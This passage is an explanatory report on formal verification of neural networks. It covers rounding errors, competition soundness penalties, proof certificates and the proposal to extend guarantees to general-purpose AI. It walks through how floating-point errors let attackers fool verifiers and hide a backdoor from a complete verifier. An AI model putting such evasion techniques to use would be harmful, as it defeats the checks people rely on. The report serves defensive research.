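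Such a guarantee can be correct even when the property is false, which would usually be the case for y ≤ 2.5 and the altered network from the first section. It doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the bad inputs, and it doesn't apply if the inputs in practice differ from those in the test.

The results of SobolBox, another tool in the competition, show how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of evidence. SobolBox searches for a network's highest and lowest outputs and reports that a property holds if the ones it finds are within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It reported that 115 ACAS Xu properties hold, and the competition counted all 115 answers as correct, but on the generated road scenes it accepted two false properties.

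### Whether guarantees could cover general-purpose AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to much more capable systems, using three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification.

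Dalrymple and colleagues argue that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems, which may soon be at least as important for safety, should meet standards at least as strict. They think that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. They believe their approach could plausibly provide such evidence while the resulting systems remain competitive.

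Even if developers should provide such evidence, it may not take the form of a proof. An alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which can combine proofs with tests and other evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines the foundations of safety cases for the most advanced AI systems.

The results in this section give reasons to doubt that a direct proof is feasible. GPT-2 has more than 1,600 times as many parameters as the larger of the two transformers that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and current language models are much larger still. Size alone might not be decisive, as VGG16 shows, but a general-purpose model also has a vast range of inputs, and attention is hard to bound even in tiny networks.

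Faster verifiers would still require a precise definition of the safety property, and "never give harmful advice" seems even harder to define than a pedestrian in a camera image. The model of the world would also have to be accurate, and a model of how an AI system affects society would have to include far more than the generative model in the taxiing proof does.

A more practical option is to verify what a general-purpose system produces instead of the system itself. If an AI system designs a flight controller, engineers can verify the controller against a precise specification without knowing how the AI system works. The controller could be as small as an ACAS Xu network, even if the system that designed it has billions of parameters. This works for products with a clear specification, such as controllers and some computer programs, but is much less useful for open-ended advice or conversation,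 where people can't specify which answers would be safe.

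## Errors in verifiers and proofs that can be checked

A verifier can report a property as proven even though the deployed network violates it. This can happen because proofs usually treat weights and neuron values as exact real numbers, while computers round the result of almost every calculation. The verifier can also contain bugs. Having a separate program check the proof protects against many of these errors, but not against a badly chosen property.

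### Rounding can break a correct proof

Networks often run in single precision, a number format that keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart. Suppose someone adds two steps to the small network from the first section:

- A = ReLU(2.5·h1 + 2.5·h2 + 100,000,000)
- B = ReLU(A − 100,000,000)
- y = 0.4·B

In exact arithmetic the large numbers cancel, so y is still h1 + h2 and never exceeds 2. A verifier that calculates with more digits will correctly prove y ≤ 2.5 for this exact-arithmetic version. But at the input (1, 0), both hidden neurons output 1, so A should be 100,000,005. Single precision rounds this to 100,000,008, so B is 8 and the network outputs 3.2.

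The result also depends on the order of the additions. If the program starts with 100,000,000 and then adds 2.5 twice, each sum rounds back to 100,000,000, and the output at (1, 0) is 0.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use such errors even without changing the network. They trained robust image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, the complete verifier that Tjeng and colleagues developed. Their attack has three steps:

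1. Take an image that the verifier considers robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to a different answer.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of the resulting image, and keep those that bring the network still closer. Stop when rounding pushes it over the border.

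The final image lies within the allowed distance, and the network misclassifies it, although the verifier has "proven" that no such image exists. Jia and Rinard found such images for five ways of computing a convolution in the PyTorch library, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. Each way has its own rounding errors, so a proof that holds on one machine may fail on another.

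Step 1 doesn't require an unusual network. If someone gradually changes a robust image into one of another class, the worst-case margin falls continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it must be positive but smaller than the rounding error.

For a fixed network, these false proofs concern images with almost no margin, so they matter most when an attacker can choose the image, and much less for an ordinary test image with a comfortable margin. An attacker who supplies the network can cause much larger errors, as the output of 3.2 shows. This could happen if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an outsider's network. Jia and Rinard also built networks that led CROWN, an incomplete verifier, to wrong results. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to hide a backdoor from a complete verifier. A backdoor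 is a deliberate fault that a particular input triggers.

### Rounding outwards

A verifier can protect its own calculations by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If it has the bound h1 + h2 ≤ 2 for the altered network, the exact upper limit on A is 100,000,005. Rounding up in single precision gives 100,000,008, and so y ≤ 3.2. The verifier can still prove y ≤ 3.5 but can no longer prove y ≤ 2.5. This outcome is correct for a network that adds h1 and h2 first.

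This works here because the verifier uses the same precision and order of additions as the network. If it rounds outwards in a more precise format, its limits are valid for the exact network but not for the deployed one, so it must widen them further to allow for the network's own rounding. When a neuron adds 4,096 products in single precision, the worst-case error is about 0.024% of the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order. That is small for one layer, but later layers can magnify it, and properties with very small margins become impossible to prove.

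Outward rounding also requires extra operations, and not all software supports it. According to Jia and Rinard, some bound-propagation verifiers already accounted for rounding in networks that compute each sum directly, but nobody had tested how well this works for faster ways of computing convolutions. Integer programming solvers with exact or conservative arithmetic also existed, but they were slow and nobody had applied them to neural networks.

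In the 2026 competition, PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness only for ordinary processors, though the tool also uses graphics processors for large networks. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as an alternative. These use a small set of values, such as whole numbers, so the verifier can model their arithmetic exactly.

### Benchmarks with known answers

A false proof is hard to notice because usually nobody knows the right answer. When tools disagree in the competition, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, the competition counts a false proof as correct.

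SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, addresses this problem with 60 artificial queries about two image-sized networks. The developers planted violations in some of the queries and made the violations hard for standard attacks to find. SuperSimple, a basic tool that uses such an attack, found none. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. Five tools each proved 14 properties, so probably 14 are true and the other 46 have planted violations.

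SAT ReLU consists of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Its developer, Edoardo Manino, knew in advance that 50 of the formulas have a solution and 50 don't. Each network has two outputs, and an input counts as a solution only if the first is at least 1 and the second is at most 0. The second output is positive unless every input value is exactly 0 or 1, so even a small numerical error can invalidate a solution. Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright and α,β-CROWN answered all 100 queries correctly.

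Ladner and colleagues report the number of penalised answers for each tool in the competition's main track:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, mostly the one about sentences |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentences, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentences, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
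| SobolBox | 2 | generated road scenes |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no penalties.

These totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Running the network on an invalid counterexample reveals the mistake at once, whereas nothing alerts the user to a false proof. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out.

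Penalties can outweigh many correct answers. NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for answering 963 of the 1,080 sentence queries correctly, but it lost 12,900 points for its other 86 answers, so it scored zero on that benchmark.

A tool that received no penalties may still be unsound. The 2026 scoring rules did not use the known answers, so a tool that wrongly "proved" a property with a planted violation lost points only if another tool found the violation. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers in future competitions.

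A developer can also look for bugs without knowing the correct answers. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that each neuron's value lies within the limits it computed. If the limits for h1 are 0 to 2 and a run gives 2.3, the limits are wrong. But this check can miss bugs, and ACT still received ten penalties.

### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes it hard to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated conditions, including those on the input, by no more than a small tolerance.

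For the small network, the property y ≤ 2 is true as long as both inputs stay between −1 and 1. Suppose the tolerance is 0.0001. One tool proves the property, and another submits the input (1.0001, 0) as a counterexample, where the output is 2.0002. This input is outside the permitted region but within the tolerance, so the competition would accept both answers although they contradict each other. The counterexample only shows that the property fails on a slightly larger region.

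The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and ignore any output that the tool reports. There are three possible results:

- If the input and the computed output meet all the conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct. Tools that claimed to have proven the property lose points.
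- If the input meets its conditions exactly but the output misses by at most 0.0001, the organisers label the counterexample "correct with tolerance". It earns full points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised.
- Otherwise the counterexample is invalid.

Under these rules, the input (1.0001, 0) is invalid. The input (1, 0) falls into the middle category because its output is exactly 2, not above 2. A tool that submits (1, 0) and a tool that proves y ≤ 2 can therefore each still earn 10 points, but the organisers no longer treat such a counterexample as evidence that the property is false.

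Ladner and colleagues describe the new rule as a compromise, because ONNX Runtime also rounds. Using one fixed version of ONNX Runtime makes the results reproducible, but another program might classify a borderline counterexample differently.

### Certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. To make a proof easy to check as well, a verifier can produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a small separate program can confirm. The user then has to trust the small program instead of the verifier.

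The three-case proof of y ≤ 2.5 for the small network shows what a certificate might contain. For each case, it lists the limits to use and the number by which to multiply each one:

| Case | Formula or limit for y | Limits and multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | y ≤ 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 1), 0.5 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | y = x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
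| Both active | y = 2·x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each formula is valid and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

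A version of Marabou produces certificates as trees, with one branch for each side of a split. In their 2025 paper on proof production, Elboher and colleagues note that these certificates tend to be large and can use a lot of memory, because their size depends heavily on the number of splits.

A certificate's size depends on how many cases the search closes. If each closed case requires 1,000 numbers of eight bytes, 200,000 cases take up about 1.6 gigabytes and 2,500 cases take up about 20 megabytes. Checking time grows in the same way, because the checker has to go through every case. Techniques that close cases earlier therefore also make certificates smaller, but each technique needs its own rules for the checker. For example, a cutting plane is safe to use only if the certificate also shows that it holds for the real network. Elboher and colleagues report that verifiers have to switch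 off techniques their proof system doesn't support, which makes the verifiers slower.

### Two proofs for a simplified network

Before 2025, verifiers that produce certificates did not support proofs based on merging neurons. A certificate for the smaller network is not enough, because a bug in the merging step could produce a network that isn't an over-approximation. Elboher and colleagues therefore require two proofs:

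1. The smaller network satisfies the property.
2. If the smaller network satisfies the property, so does the original.

The two proofs together imply that the original network satisfies the property. They are independent, so a developer can combine any verifier that produces certificates with any merging method that has its own proof rules.

The procedure refines the smaller network in the usual way, with any fast verifier and without producing certificates. It generates the two proofs only after a check succeeds, so it spends no time on certificates for networks it will discard.

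Elboher and colleagues work out the second proof for Ladner and Althoff's merging method, which removes neurons and widens the biases in the next layer to compensate. In their example, the method removes three neurons. Two output 0 and have outgoing weights of 1, and the third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11 and has an outgoing weight of −5. Together they contribute between −5·0.11 = −0.55 and −5·0.09 = −0.45 to the next neuron, so the method adds this range to that neuron's bias. The checker repeats the multiplication and confirms that all the remaining weights match the original network. It then does the same for each further layer.

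Marabou normally requires each bias to be a single number. One way to give a bias a range is to add an input that can take any value in that range and feeds directly into the neuron.

The printed example seems to give the extra input the wrong range. It uses −0.05 to 0.45, the range calculated for the network's output, instead of −0.55 to −0.45. The two ranges don't overlap, so the query would leave out every value the removed neurons can contribute. A proof about this query could be valid and still not apply to the original network. The checker therefore also has to confirm that both proofs concern the same smaller network.

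Elboher and colleagues present their method as work in progress. They had not yet implemented or tested it, so they report no measurements of certificate size or checking time. They expect smaller certificates because merged networks usually have fewer neurons. This is plausible when a coarse network is enough, but refinement can add back many of the neurons.

Competitors don't yet have to produce certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal.

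Even an exact certificate doesn't rule out rounding errors in the deployed network. For the network with the added steps A and B, a checker would correctly confirm that y ≤ 2.5 in exact arithmetic, but the computer would still output 3.2. The certificate would also have to cover the rounding errors that can occur when the network runs.

### Images that cannot occur

A certificate confirms the property that someone wrote down, which may differ from the one they wanted. Making the two match can be hard, for example with direct-perception networks for driving, which take a camera image and output something the car can act on, such as the next point to drive towards. An engineer might want to prove that such a network never sends the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

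The input region should contain every image of a right-hand bend that the camera could record, and exclude images that cannot occur. A region containing every combination of pixels would probably include meaningless patterns that make the car steer left, while one limited to small changes to known photographs would leave out most real roads.

The engineer can describe the values of neurons in a late layer instead of describing the images. Suppose h1 and h2 in the small network both stay between 0 and 1 for all the recorded inputs. The last layer alone then shows that y ≤ 2 for any input that keeps h1 and h2 in these ranges. While the car is driving, a monitor can check that the neurons stay within the ranges and raise an alarm if they don't. This approach also leaves a much smaller network to verify, though the ranges may still include combinations of values that no real image produces.

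The ranges alone don't show whether the road bends to the right. The engineer could train a second network to recognise right-hand bends from the same neurons. The verifier could then prove that whenever the second network detects a right-hand bend, the first one doesn't send the car far to the left. Even if a checker confirms this statement exactly, the car can still turn the wrong way without violating the property if the second network misses a bend in fog.
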